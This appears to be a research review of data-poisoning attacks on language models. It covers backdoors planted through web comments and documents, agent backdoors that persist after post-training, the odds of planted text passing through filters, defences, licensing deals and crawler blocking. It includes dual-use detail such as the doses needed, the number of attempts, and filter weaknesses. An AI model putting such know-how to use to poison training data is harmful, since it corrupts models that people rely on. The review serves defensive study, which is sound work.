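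The experiments tested two kinds of cue: one that can occur naturally in a user's request, and one that appears only if an attacker places it in something the agent reads. When planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, or 100 million tokens, the natural cue led the largest agent to take the target action at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The rate was 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest.

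Counting the best of 32 tries is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the behaviour look more regular than it is. In a single try, the largest agent took the action 50.9% of the time. With the attacker-placed cue, it took the action at least once in 32 tries for 10.5% of prompts, and 1.8% of the time in a single try. If the chance had been 1.8% per try for every prompt, about 44% of prompts would have produced the action at least once in 32 tries. The backdoor must therefore have worked on a small group of prompts and hardly at all on the rest.

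Clean post-training didn't remove the backdoor. With the natural cue, the largest model's 32-try rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, presumably because the model didn't learn to act as an agent until that stage. The two later stages barely changed the rate.

A developer who relied on ordinary capability tests would not have detected the poisoning. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model, and they were about as good at routine computer tasks. No agent took the planted action on the test set of routine tasks.

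The paper's abstract also states, right after the 92% figure, that the attack still works at a planted share of 0.0005%. But the researchers tested that share in the largest model only with the weaker, attacker-placed cue, and with one run per amount.

| Planted share | Tokens | Documents | Prompts with the action in at least one of 32 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000 | 20.0% |
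| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The 20.0% in the first row comes from the most successful of three otherwise identical runs, and the least successful reached 3.8%. The 1.4% in the last row is 14 prompts out of 1,000. The same model never took the action on those tasks without the cue, so the effect is probably real, though very weak.

These results can't show whether the amount of poisoned text or its share of the corpus matters. In the main runs, every model was trained on the same corpus, so a poisoned share of 0.1% was always the same 100 million tokens. Larger models were easier to poison with a given amount of text, but these runs didn't test what happens when the corpus grows.

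In an appendix, Hu and colleagues report extra runs in which each model size had its own corpus. With 50,000 planted documents and the attacker-placed cue, the success rates in 32 tries were 0.6% for the smallest model (15 billion tokens), 20.8% for the middle one (40 billion) and 0.8% for the largest (100 billion). Neither a fixed count nor a fixed share of planted documents predicts this rise and fall. The pattern may just be noise, since there was only one run per size and identical runs vary so much.

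In the same appendix, 250 planted documents had no effect in any of five runs. These documents were much shorter than those used by Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens each, so the result doesn't directly contradict theirs. But 2,500 of the short documents contain slightly more text than the 250 longer ones that were enough to produce gibberish, and the best result with 2,500 was the 1.4% reported above. Planting an action that survives post-training seems to take far more text than planting a crude behaviour that is measured straight after pretraining. There is therefore no good reason to expect the figure of 250, which is right for one simple backdoor, to hold for others.

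A developer who searches the corpus for an unwanted response can miss the text planted to teach it, because the response need not appear there. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models with up to 1.4 billion parameters a secret response that never appeared in the training text, using less than 0.005% of the tokens. They present this as a way for the owners of a dataset to prove that someone trained on it.

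### The missing test on a full pipeline

All the language-model experiments here put the planted documents straight into the corpus. A real attacker has to get them through crawling, filtering and deduplication first. Graf and colleagues estimate that a web comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, so getting 250 documents into the corpus would take about 192,000 attempts. Even that many might not be enough, because most comments are far shorter than the 1,680-token documents that Souly and colleagues used.

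The text's effect would then have to survive a much longer pretraining run, mid-training on selected data, and commercial-scale post-training. None of these studies included mid-training. No experiment has tested a live attack on a frontier developer's full pipeline, and outside researchers could hardly run one responsibly, because a successful attack would put a backdoor into a product that people use.

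Developers could safely approximate such a test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end. A developer who added the same few hundred harmless documents to each new model's training data would learn within a few releases whether the number needed to plant a backdoor stays constant as the corpus grows.

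## What tracing studies show about filtering

Graf and colleagues studied how planted text gets into the corpus, the step that the poisoning experiments skipped. They replaced existing comments on saved web pages with their own, without posting anything on real websites, and followed the planted comments through the extraction software and filters behind Olmo 3's web data. They then trained models on similar comments to see whether these had any effect.

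### The odds for one comment

The inclusion probability is a product of three chances:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Simple rules about length, symbols and repetition then let through 28.8% of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, which makes 5.5% for filtering as a whole. The result is

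0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

An attacker would therefore need about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that was enough for a crude backdoor. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting.

The 190,000 figure counts pages drawn at random, about 97 in 100 of which have no comments. Someone who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts. But only 23% of comment pages had a form that worked without an account, and a saved page doesn't show whether the site blocks bots or holds comments for approval. The true number could be well above or below 190,000. The estimate also applies to one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use quite different ones.

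The researchers also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's corpus. That comparison overstates the attack's scale, because an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, and each success would add fewer than 40 words rather than a whole article.

The filters treated planted and ordinary comments almost alike, passing 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones. Most of the rejected pages presumably failed for reasons unrelated to the comment, such as being in German.

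Advertisements did not provide a way to get text into training data in this test, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of sites. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three-quarters of them held their content in frames closed off from the page's text. The few with readable text contained only Google's topic suggestions and stray code. The test left out sponsored articles, which site owners publish as ordinary text, so paying for those may still work.

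The team asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia. This destroyed about 99% of the gibberish strings but kept 65.3% of the claims that one product beats another. On pages meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the rewrite kept the harmful content 70% of the time but the backdoor cue only 6.7% of the time. Rewriting therefore looks like a decent defence against backdoors with odd-looking cues, though a cue made of everyday words would probably survive more often.

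### What the planted comments did to models

For the training test, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted text favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. The team measured its effect by swapping the two names in a sentence and checking which version the model found more likely. Models trained without the planted text preferred the favoured name 52% to 55% of the time. When 0.1% of the tokens were planted, that share rose by 17 to 21 percentage points at every model size and with all three layouts of the planted text.

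The lower doses help address whether planted beliefs depend on the amount of text or on its share of the corpus, a question the backdoor experiments left open. The amount is each share multiplied by the size of the corpus.

| Planted tokens | Model size | Planted share | Rise in preference before post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
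| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

When the amount of planted text is the same, a tenfold difference in its share of the corpus hardly matters, and the other model sizes show roughly the same pattern. So adding clean text doesn't seem to dilute a planted preference, at least when few honest pages discuss the choice. As in the backdoor experiments, though, larger models learn faster, which could hide some dilution. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, 280,000 tokens is about 5,700 comments in the finished corpus, which would take over four million attempts on random pages.

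Most of this effect disappeared when the team trained the models to follow instructions, using clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. At the 0.1% dose, the rise shrank from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model, from 20.7 to 0.9 in the 709-million-parameter model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Each figure averages only 60 held-out comparisons, so the remaining rises of 0.9 and 2.6 points could be chance. The largest model's remaining preference was also about the same at a hundredth of the dose, which would be odd if the effect were real.

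### Why some effects outlast post-training

The results were much more worrying in the two studies that put backdoored models through full, clean post-training. In every row below, 0.1% of the data was planted.

| Study | Planted effect | Largest model | After clean post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company or product | 1.3 billion | 2.6 of 19.0 points left |
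| Zhang and colleagues | Preference for a product, or a false fact | 7 billion | Still measurable |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish on cue | 7 billion | Still strong |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests on cue | 7 billion | No measurable increase |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful action on a natural cue | 4 billion | 92.7% of prompts, in 32 tries |

The cue probably explains part of the difference. Clean post-training data, like clean web text, rarely contain it, whereas every balanced answer about two products works against a planted preference. But the cue can't be the whole explanation, because the preferences Zhang and colleagues planted also had no cue, and they lasted.

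The dose can't explain it either. Zhang and colleagues used about a million tokens for each comparison, while Graf and colleagues' largest model saw 52 million about a single pair. But that text was only 40 short passages, so the model must have seen each one roughly 26,000 times and may have learned the wording more than the opinion. In their tests, Zhang and colleagues asked reworded versions of the planted questions, while Graf and colleagues asked about reasons the planted text hadn't given. Graf and colleagues also tested the untuned models in the same layout as the planted text but the tuned ones in a chat layout, which may account for some of the apparent fading.

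Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the post-training recipe. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean round of preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people like better, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training barely weakened the backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted in their largest agent. In their study, changing only the style of the planted documents moved the final rate from 3.2% to 92.7%. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a backdoor is more likely to survive if it starts out strong and the clean training doesn't work against it.

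An obvious next experiment is to plant a preference and a backdoor in the same model and then post-train it. Until someone does that, developers would be unwise to rely on post-training to undo the effects of adversarial text in the corpus.

### What quality filters measure

Quality filters don't check whether a claim is true, and they score each document as a whole. A forty-word comment makes up 4% of a thousand-word article, so it barely affects the article's score.

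*Anti-AI in the Wild* tested four public sets of filters on the output of Poison Fountain, the service that feeds faulty code to crawlers. Three people checked a sample of the code and found defects in 66.5% of it. The filters from StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. The code that passed was almost as faulty as the unfiltered code. This test assumes that someone uploads the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2's data come from public repositories.

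Poison Fountain also produces faulty prose, and three web-text pipelines kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it. The strict pipelines kept only 0.2% and 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, so they weren't removing the faulty prose because of its errors. Most of the removals came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter.

A classifier trained on good examples can misjudge text because of its style. One such classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's prose above its cut-off, but only 11.2% of real English web pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting alone reversed another classifier's decision on about 7% of documents. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on questions and answers gave some well-written, informative pages a 0% chance of being good,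 apparently because they were in the style of news articles. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that these classifiers help by discarding bad text, and that the text they keep doesn't much resemble the good examples.

People who plant comments seem to gain surprisingly little from testing drafts against the public filters. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using the filters' feedback, and survival didn't rise significantly, probably because the rest of the page decided the outcome. People who control a whole page have more to gain. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, one small formatting change raised the survival of meaningless generated pages from 16.4% to 91.9%.

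So far, very little of this material seems to have reached training data. The same researchers confirmed only 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl from the first half of 2026. They also searched FineWeb, a public training corpus, for pages from a well-known crawler trap, a site that serves endless generated text. Common Crawl had saved 36 of the site's pages in the period they searched, and one of those was in FineWeb.

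### Filters that look for poison

Filters can remove crude poison. Bouaziz and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf quality classifier easily removed the odd-looking text they had used to teach a model a secret response. Filters can also remove text by subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) screened pretraining data for text related to biological weapons and trained models on what was left. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions how much of those models' resistance to relearning the subject comes from the filtering, but screening a large corpus for one subject is evidently practical. A planted preference for a car maker is harder to filter because it looks like any other review and lacks the telltale vocabulary of a page about pathogens.

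Detectors do much worse on poison that resembles ordinary text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most set-ups found none of the poison. The best missed most of it and scored 0.378 out of 1 on a measure that combines catching poison with avoiding false alarms. Six language models given the human checkers' list of defects for Poison Fountain's output also did poorly. Their agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.92.

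*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on fine-tuning data that survived 11 defences, including a model given an exact description of the attack. But the attack's strength depended on how much of the dataset was poisoned, and most of the paper's datasets were entirely poisoned. Someone who writes web comments can poison only a far smaller share of a dataset.

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must catch almost all the poison. If 10,000 planted documents reach a filter and 250 are enough for the attack to work, the filter has to catch more than 97.5% of them. False alarms matter much less, because a developer who already discards 79 of every 80 captured documents can tolerate losing another 1% of honest ones. But some kinds of text may be lost more than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large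 Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that aggressive filtering can remove minority dialects and specialised technical writing.

### Using where a text came from

When a filter can't detect poisoned text from its wording, it might still detect it from its source. Graf and colleagues propose three defences of this kind but don't test any of them.

Developers could remove comments before extraction or filter them more strictly than the article above them. This addresses the weakness directly, and removing comments under news stories would probably lose little useful text. But on forums and question-and-answer sites, the useful text consists of posts by strangers, so a blanket rule would discard many good explanations. Either approach would also do nothing about Pravda pages, whose publishers own the sites.

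Filtering by source would cover those pages. A developer can give less weight to pages with open comment forms and block known propaganda domains. One blocklist entry removes thousands of pages, whatever their wording, but doesn't remove copies on other sites. *Anti-AI in the Wild* adds that opponents of AI often announce their tools in public. Its researchers found all three captured sites in their main count through Reddit posts, and a developer could find such sites the same way.

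Developers could also compare snapshots of a page over time and flag new comments as risky. This should work best on old articles that suddenly attract praise for a fungicide. But it would also flag the honest comments that active discussions gain every day, and pages at newly crawled addresses have no earlier snapshot to compare.

Site owners can help too. WordPress, the most common publishing software, runs 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could close many open comment forms at once.

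### The impossibility argument

Some researchers doubt that any such measures can make a large model safe. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that high accuracy and strong security are incompatible. They assume that the model has a vast number of parameters and memorizes much of its data. They also assume that the data come from many unverified people, that the honest ones write very different things, and that the developer can't tell them from the malicious ones.

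They treat training as repeated averaging. Each contributor's text pulls the model's weights in some direction, and the weights move by the average of these pulls. To train securely, a developer would need to average only the pulls from honest contributors.

Suppose 1,000 people rate the fungicide, and the developer knows that 10 of them are lying but not which ones. Of the ratings, 990 are −1 and 10 are +1. If the 10 people who gave +1 are the liars, the honest average is −1. If they are honest and 10 of the others are lying, it is (10 − 980) / 990 ≈ −0.98. The ratings are the same in both cases, so any algorithm must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be off by at least 0.01 in one of them.

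In general, with N contributors, f of them malicious, and pulls of length at most Δ, the worst-case error is at least

f × Δ / (N − f).

The error grows with Δ, which is large when honest people disagree strongly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume Δ grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a trillion parameters give a Δ of a million. If one contributor in 1,000 is malicious, the error is at least about 1,000. They report the square of this, a million.

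An error of 1,000 is only a thousandth of Δ, so this is less serious than it sounds. But an attacker can concentrate the whole error on one behaviour, as a backdoor does, without harming the rest of the model.

The assumptions fit the web fairly well where people disagree and nobody knows who wrote what. They fit less well elsewhere, because developers know something about their sources, and any reliable evidence of who is honest distinguishes the two cases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend certifying the people who provide data, and note that learning can be made secure when most contributors are honest and supply plenty of similar data. Developers can also limit the influence of any one example, which lowers Δ but loses some real information.

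The step from averages to finished models is also weaker than the formula, because the cited equivalence between poisoned data and malicious pulls holds for simple models such as linear regression, and large language models are not simple in this sense. Most importantly, the result rules out a guarantee against every possible attack, but it doesn't show that a particular attack takes few resources or is likely to work.

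### Making attacks expensive

A developer who can't guarantee that an attack will fail can still make it more expensive. Suppose a comment costs one cent to post, so the 6,300 comments needed for 250 to survive cost $63. The developer then adds three layers of filtering, each far from perfect: a tool that removes nine comments in ten, source rules that remove four-fifths of the rest, and a detector that catches half of what remains. Only one planted comment in 100 gets past all three layers, so the attacker now needs 630,000 comments, which cost $6,300.

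The multiplication works only if the layers fail independently. A fluent comment on a respected site may get past both the source rules and the detector, which would make the true increase smaller. $6,300 is also a small sum for a government, given that Novara Media puts the cost of Israel's campaign to influence chatbots at $100,000. Posting 630,000 comments unnoticed would probably be harder than paying for them.

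Someone who targets a secret pipeline also has to wait for the next model before finding out whether the comments had any effect. By then, the developer may have changed the filters. A marketer who wants chatbots to recommend a fungicide next month can get results sooner through retrieval, so the attackers most likely to target training data are those who can wait.

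## What licensing deals and crawler blocking show about developers' choices

A developer who can't reliably filter out planted text could buy text from known publishers instead of collecting pages from strangers. AI companies have signed many such deals since 2023, and many publishers have blocked AI crawlers. Most of the deals seem to add to web text rather than replace it, and lawsuits and the demand for current news explain them better than hostile content does.

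### Counting the deals

Rob Kelly, who writes about media and AI, keeps a widely used count of publicly reported AI licensing deals. The count was 91 by June 2026, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), and 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). About half of the 91 deals are with news publishers. The rest include deals for music, images and video, so the count isn't limited to text.

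Kelly relies on press releases and news reports, so he misses any deal that both sides keep quiet. A former Meta dealmaker told him there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, or between 4,550 and 9,100 in all. This is one insider's guess, but even if it is ten times too high, most deals are private.

The public deals have shifted from training towards live access, which lets an AI system use a publisher's current articles in its answers. Kelly counted 2 deals with live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and he projected 34 of 36 deals for 2026. He also says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while 40% to 50% now emphasise it. A deal can include training rights without emphasising them, so the decline in training rights is probably smaller than it looks.

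The shift may also look larger than it is because some deals are secret. Live access is hard to hide, because the answers often credit the publisher. A developer who buys text only for training can keep the purchase secret, and has a reason to if competitors could learn something about its data from the purchase.

### What the money buys

Quartz, a business news site, collected reported prices for the older deals in the table below. The two newest have no public price.

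| Deal | Price and term | Reported use | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and News Corp (May 2024) | Over $250 million for five years | Display in answers and improvement of OpenAI's products | Both companies announced it, the price is from the Wall Street Journal |
| Google and Reddit (early 2024) | About $60 million a year | Training Gemini models | Reddit's prospectus discloses $203 million in data contracts, with terms of two to three years |
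| Amazon and The New York Times (May 2025) | $20 million to $25 million a year | Summaries and excerpts in Amazon products, and training | Announced, the price is from the Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic and the Associated Press (November 2026) | Undisclosed | Election-night polling data in Claude's answers | Two people who spoke to Adweek |
| Meta and Condé Nast (November 2026) | Multi-year, price undisclosed | Undisclosed | Two people who spoke to Digiday |

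Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press (AP) is the clearest example of paying for current information. On 3 November, Claude users who asked for polling data got up-to-the-minute answers credited to the AP. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, notes that Adweek's report on the deal doesn't mention the AP's archive, election results or race calls. If Adweek's description is complete, the deal adds nothing to Claude's training data. Neither company has confirmed the deal, and Anthropic's *Partnerships* page had no entry for it on 11 November.

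Meta's purchases are harder to classify. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Condé Nast's former chief executive told an internal meeting about the deal. A consultant quoted in the article thinks product and lifestyle journalism could help Meta's shopping features. But Davies also writes that Meta signed seven earlier deals to incorporate publishers' content into its language model Llama, which could mean training, live answers or both. One of those publishers calls its contract a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal".

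Some academic publishers have sold text that is more obviously useful for training. Wiley made two deals worth $23 million and $21 million, and the owner of Taylor & Francis expected over $75 million in AI revenue in one year, according to Quartz. Much of these publishers' text is edited, specialised and behind a paywall, so a developer who buys it gets text an ordinary crawl would miss.

Licensed news could replace only a small part of the web text in a training corpus. A newspaper that publishes 200 articles a day, each 1,300 tokens long, produces about 95 million tokens a year. A developer who licensed 20 years of archives from 50 such newspapers would have 95 billion tokens, about 2% of the web text in Olmo 3's mix. A good model might need less web text than that mix contains.

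Newer contracts increasingly tie payment to use. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, has a usage-based deal with Amazon. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first buyer of a collective licence, a single agreement that covers many publishers. Under this licence, according to a description quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026), a publisher earns less when an AI product only checks a fact against its article than when the product displays detailed results and credits the publisher. Usage-based payment works for AI answers because a computer can log each use. It would be much harder to apply to training, where nobody can reliably determine how much one article contributed to the weights.

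### What the courts have settled

The largest payment to copyright owners so far is a legal settlement. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers about $1.5 billion (€1.3 billion in Euronews' *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record*, 2026). That is roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books.

That payment is weaker evidence of pressure to leave the open web than its size suggests, because the case was about pirated books. American law allows some copying without permission, called fair use. According to the law professor Contreras (2026), the judge in the Anthropic case held that training a language model on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. A developer could respond by buying its books and continuing to crawl the web.

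In a case against Meta, a second judge in the same district thought training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors who sued hadn't developed the evidence. Both decisions depended on the facts before the court, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use sided with the copyright owner. In September 2026, it upheld Thomson Reuters' win against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). But Ross's product competed directly with Westlaw and didn't generate text. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May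 Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports, though lawyers expect other plaintiffs to test its reasoning soon.

Music publishers are still suing Anthropic over training Claude on song lyrics. The judge heard arguments on 21 October 2026 without ruling, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She seemed open to the fair-use defence, but at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

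The New York Times' case against OpenAI matters most for web text because it concerns news articles that OpenAI collected online. According to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the company trained the disputed models on a filtered version of Common Crawl and on datasets it built from many other websites, aiming for a "broad and diverse swath of text" rather than any particular category. OpenAI defends this as fair use and reports that its expert found only 24 word-for-word copies of the disputed articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which is relevant to whether the model replaces the originals.

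This is good evidence of how OpenAI built those models, but not of its plans. Even a company about to stop training on the open web would defend having done so in the past, because it could owe damages.

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) supports OpenAI on the main point, arguing that training is fair use, and warns that only the largest companies might be able to afford licences. A footnote adds that publishers can still sell access to real-time and paywalled content whether or not training is fair use. This distinction helps explain the shift towards live access. A developer that expects to win in court has little reason to pay for the right to train on public pages, but winning wouldn't give it access to paywalled articles or live polling data.

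### Keeping crawlers out

Developers' choices also depend on what publishers leave open. In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, examined early restrictions in the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 domains used in three training corpora. Within a year, sites had fully restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, a corpus made from Common Crawl, and 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the corpus, though crawlers can't easily read such terms and courts may not enforce them.

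A robots.txt file is only a request, but a site's server can refuse to send a page. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It also started testing pay-per-crawl, which lets a site owner set a price per request. A crawler receives the page if it agrees to pay and a "payment required" message if it doesn't.

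Pay-per-crawl suits live answers much better than bulk collection for training, because a developer collecting training data pays for pages before filtering them. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per page, the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix would cost $3.15 million, but the 252.6 billion documents originally captured, including repeat visits, would cost about $253 million. That is nearly a hundred times what the institute says it spent on the whole development run. At the same price, a crawler that fetches five pages to answer one question would pay half a cent.

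The Guardian, the BBC, the Financial Times and other publishers launched a coalition called SPUR in February 2026 to agree on common standards for AI licensing. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that more than 40 members joined in October, including The New York Times and The Economist.

A common technical standard has been harder to agree on. A robots.txt file sets rules for crawlers rather than for uses, so a site owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to know what each company's crawler is for. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in 2025 to define a shared vocabulary for such preferences. Its participants disagreed about where search ends and AI use begins. A search engine that displays an AI-generated answer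 above its links does both, and publishers and search companies have opposite interests in how a standard treats it.

Developers' legal arguments may encourage more blocking. OpenAI claims an implied licence to use the publishers' articles in live browsing. It cites *Field v. Google*, a 2006 case in which a court found that a writer had implicitly allowed Google to store copies of his pages because he knew how to opt out and hadn't done so. If courts accept that reasoning for AI, a publisher who leaves its site open risks giving permission, so careful publishers would have another reason to block crawlers.

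### Who stays open

If careful publishers block crawlers and people who want to influence AI models invite them, the text that developers can collect gets worse even if the web as a whole does not. The size of this selection effect depends on how much the two groups differ:

adversarial share of open sites = A × (1 − a) / [A × (1 − a) + H × (1 − h)],

where A and H are the numbers of adversarial and honest sites, and a and h are the shares of each that block.

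In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023. If 100 of 1,000 news sites published misinformation, these rates would leave about 91 of them open to every AI crawler, along with 360 of the 900 reputable sites. Blocking alone would therefore raise misinformation's share from 10% of all the sites to about 20% of the open ones.

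That calculation gives an upper limit for any single crawler, because a site that blocks one may admit another. The study also found that some servers in both groups refused AI crawlers directly, so robots.txt files don't show all the blocking. Misinformation sites are only a rough proxy for adversarial ones, since most of them presumably want to mislead people rather than AI models.

The selection effect should be smaller across a whole training corpus than in news. The Data Provenance Initiative's figures suggest this, since the closures were concentrated among the best-maintained sources. Most of the web consists of shops, company pages and personal sites whose owners may never have thought about AI crawlers. Old text also stays available. If a newspaper blocked Common Crawl in 2024, its older articles remain in earlier crawls, so a developer who pools a hundred crawls loses mainly recent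 articles. The selection effect should therefore be strongest for recent events, which propagandists also target most.

Default blocking could make the effect much stronger, because it also removes sites whose owners don't care either way. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sites, 100 have owners who deliberately block AI crawlers, 800 have owners who never change a setting, 80 belong to honest businesses that want AI systems to mention them, and 20 are run by influence campaigns. If the default is open, crawlers can reach 900 sites, and the campaigns run 2.2% of them. If the default is closed, crawlers can reach only the 100 sites whose owners chose to let them in, and the campaigns run 20% of those. This is an extreme case, since Cloudflare's default covers only new sites on one network. Default blocking would also remove many content farms whose owners never touch the setting.

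No one has directly measured how crawler blocking affects training data. The jump in Common Crawl's captures of the English-language Pravda site is more likely due to a change in the crawler's ranking of the site than to the departure of newspapers. Researchers could test the effect of blocking fairly easily by taking a fixed list of reputable and misinformation sites and using Common Crawl's public index to count each group's pages in every crawl since 2023. If the reputable sites' pages dropped soon after they changed their robots.txt files while the other group's held steady, blocking would be the obvious explanation.

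A developer can offset the effect of crawler blocking by licensing the blocked content, if it can afford to. Anthropic had no such deals until November 2026, and Ehsan reports that publishers kept blocking its crawlers. A company that is blocked and has no licenses has worse access to current news than its rivals, regardless of its views on fair use.

### Why developers pay

Legal risk is a common explanation for the deals. The digital rights group EFF, which supports the developers' fair-use argument, writes that developers are signing as many deals as possible to stave off lawsuits. The Brazilian newspaper Folha fits this explanation, since it settled its suit against OpenAI by signing a commercial agreement. But OpenAI has around 20 publisher deals and a similar number of active lawsuits, while Anthropic had signed no news deals before its deal with the AP, and no news publisher had sued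 it. Deals may settle particular disputes without doing much to prevent new ones.

The need for fresh text explains the recent deals better. News publishers account for 48 of the 91 deals in Kelly's June count, even though their archives would make up only a small part of a training corpus. An assistant needs current reporting to answer questions about an election that is happening that day. Davies makes a similar point about Meta, whose assistant Muse is expanding into new countries, where new users ask about local news, sports and politics.

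Developers say less about their motives than outsiders do. Media executives whom Ehsan cites say that as late as August, Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' content and had no plans to license it. In its court brief, OpenAI emphasises the breadth of web text, which is a reason to keep using the open web. Quality probably matters in the academic deals, but reports of those deals give prices rather than the buyers' reasons.

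Public descriptions of licensing deals hardly mention security. A developer worried about planted text would want a contract that excluded reader comments and required the publisher to supply edit histories and report hacked accounts. The published descriptions include no such terms, but the contracts are mostly secret, so some may contain them. A developer could also gain some protection without seeking it, because an assistant that gets its news from a licensed feed has less need to search the sites where propagandists publish.

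Developers' choice of sellers is more revealing, because two of the most frequent in Kelly's count, Reddit and Wikipedia, publish text written almost entirely by members of the public. Kelly counts five deals for Reddit and six for Wikipedia and its parent foundation. Google pays roughly $60 million a year for the right to use Reddit's posts, including any written by a fungicide maker's employee posing as a satisfied gardener.

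A licensed feed could still make such posts easier to catch than a crawl would, if it included each account's age, the votes on each post and notices of later deletions. The deletion notices matter most, because a developer may already have a copy of a post that is later removed. If a moderator removes the fake gardener's post after two days, a developer who received it on the first day keeps it unless the feed reports the removal and someone acts on it before training starts.

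## What training runs show about replacing open web text

A developer who gave up the open web would need several trillion tokens from somewhere else. Researchers have trained models on openly licensed text, on pages whose owners haven't objected, and on text from other models. None of these fully replaces the web, and text about everyday subjects and recent events is the hardest to replace.

### How much text there is

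The best-known estimate of the supply comes from the research institute Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) put the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that, if trends continued, developers would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

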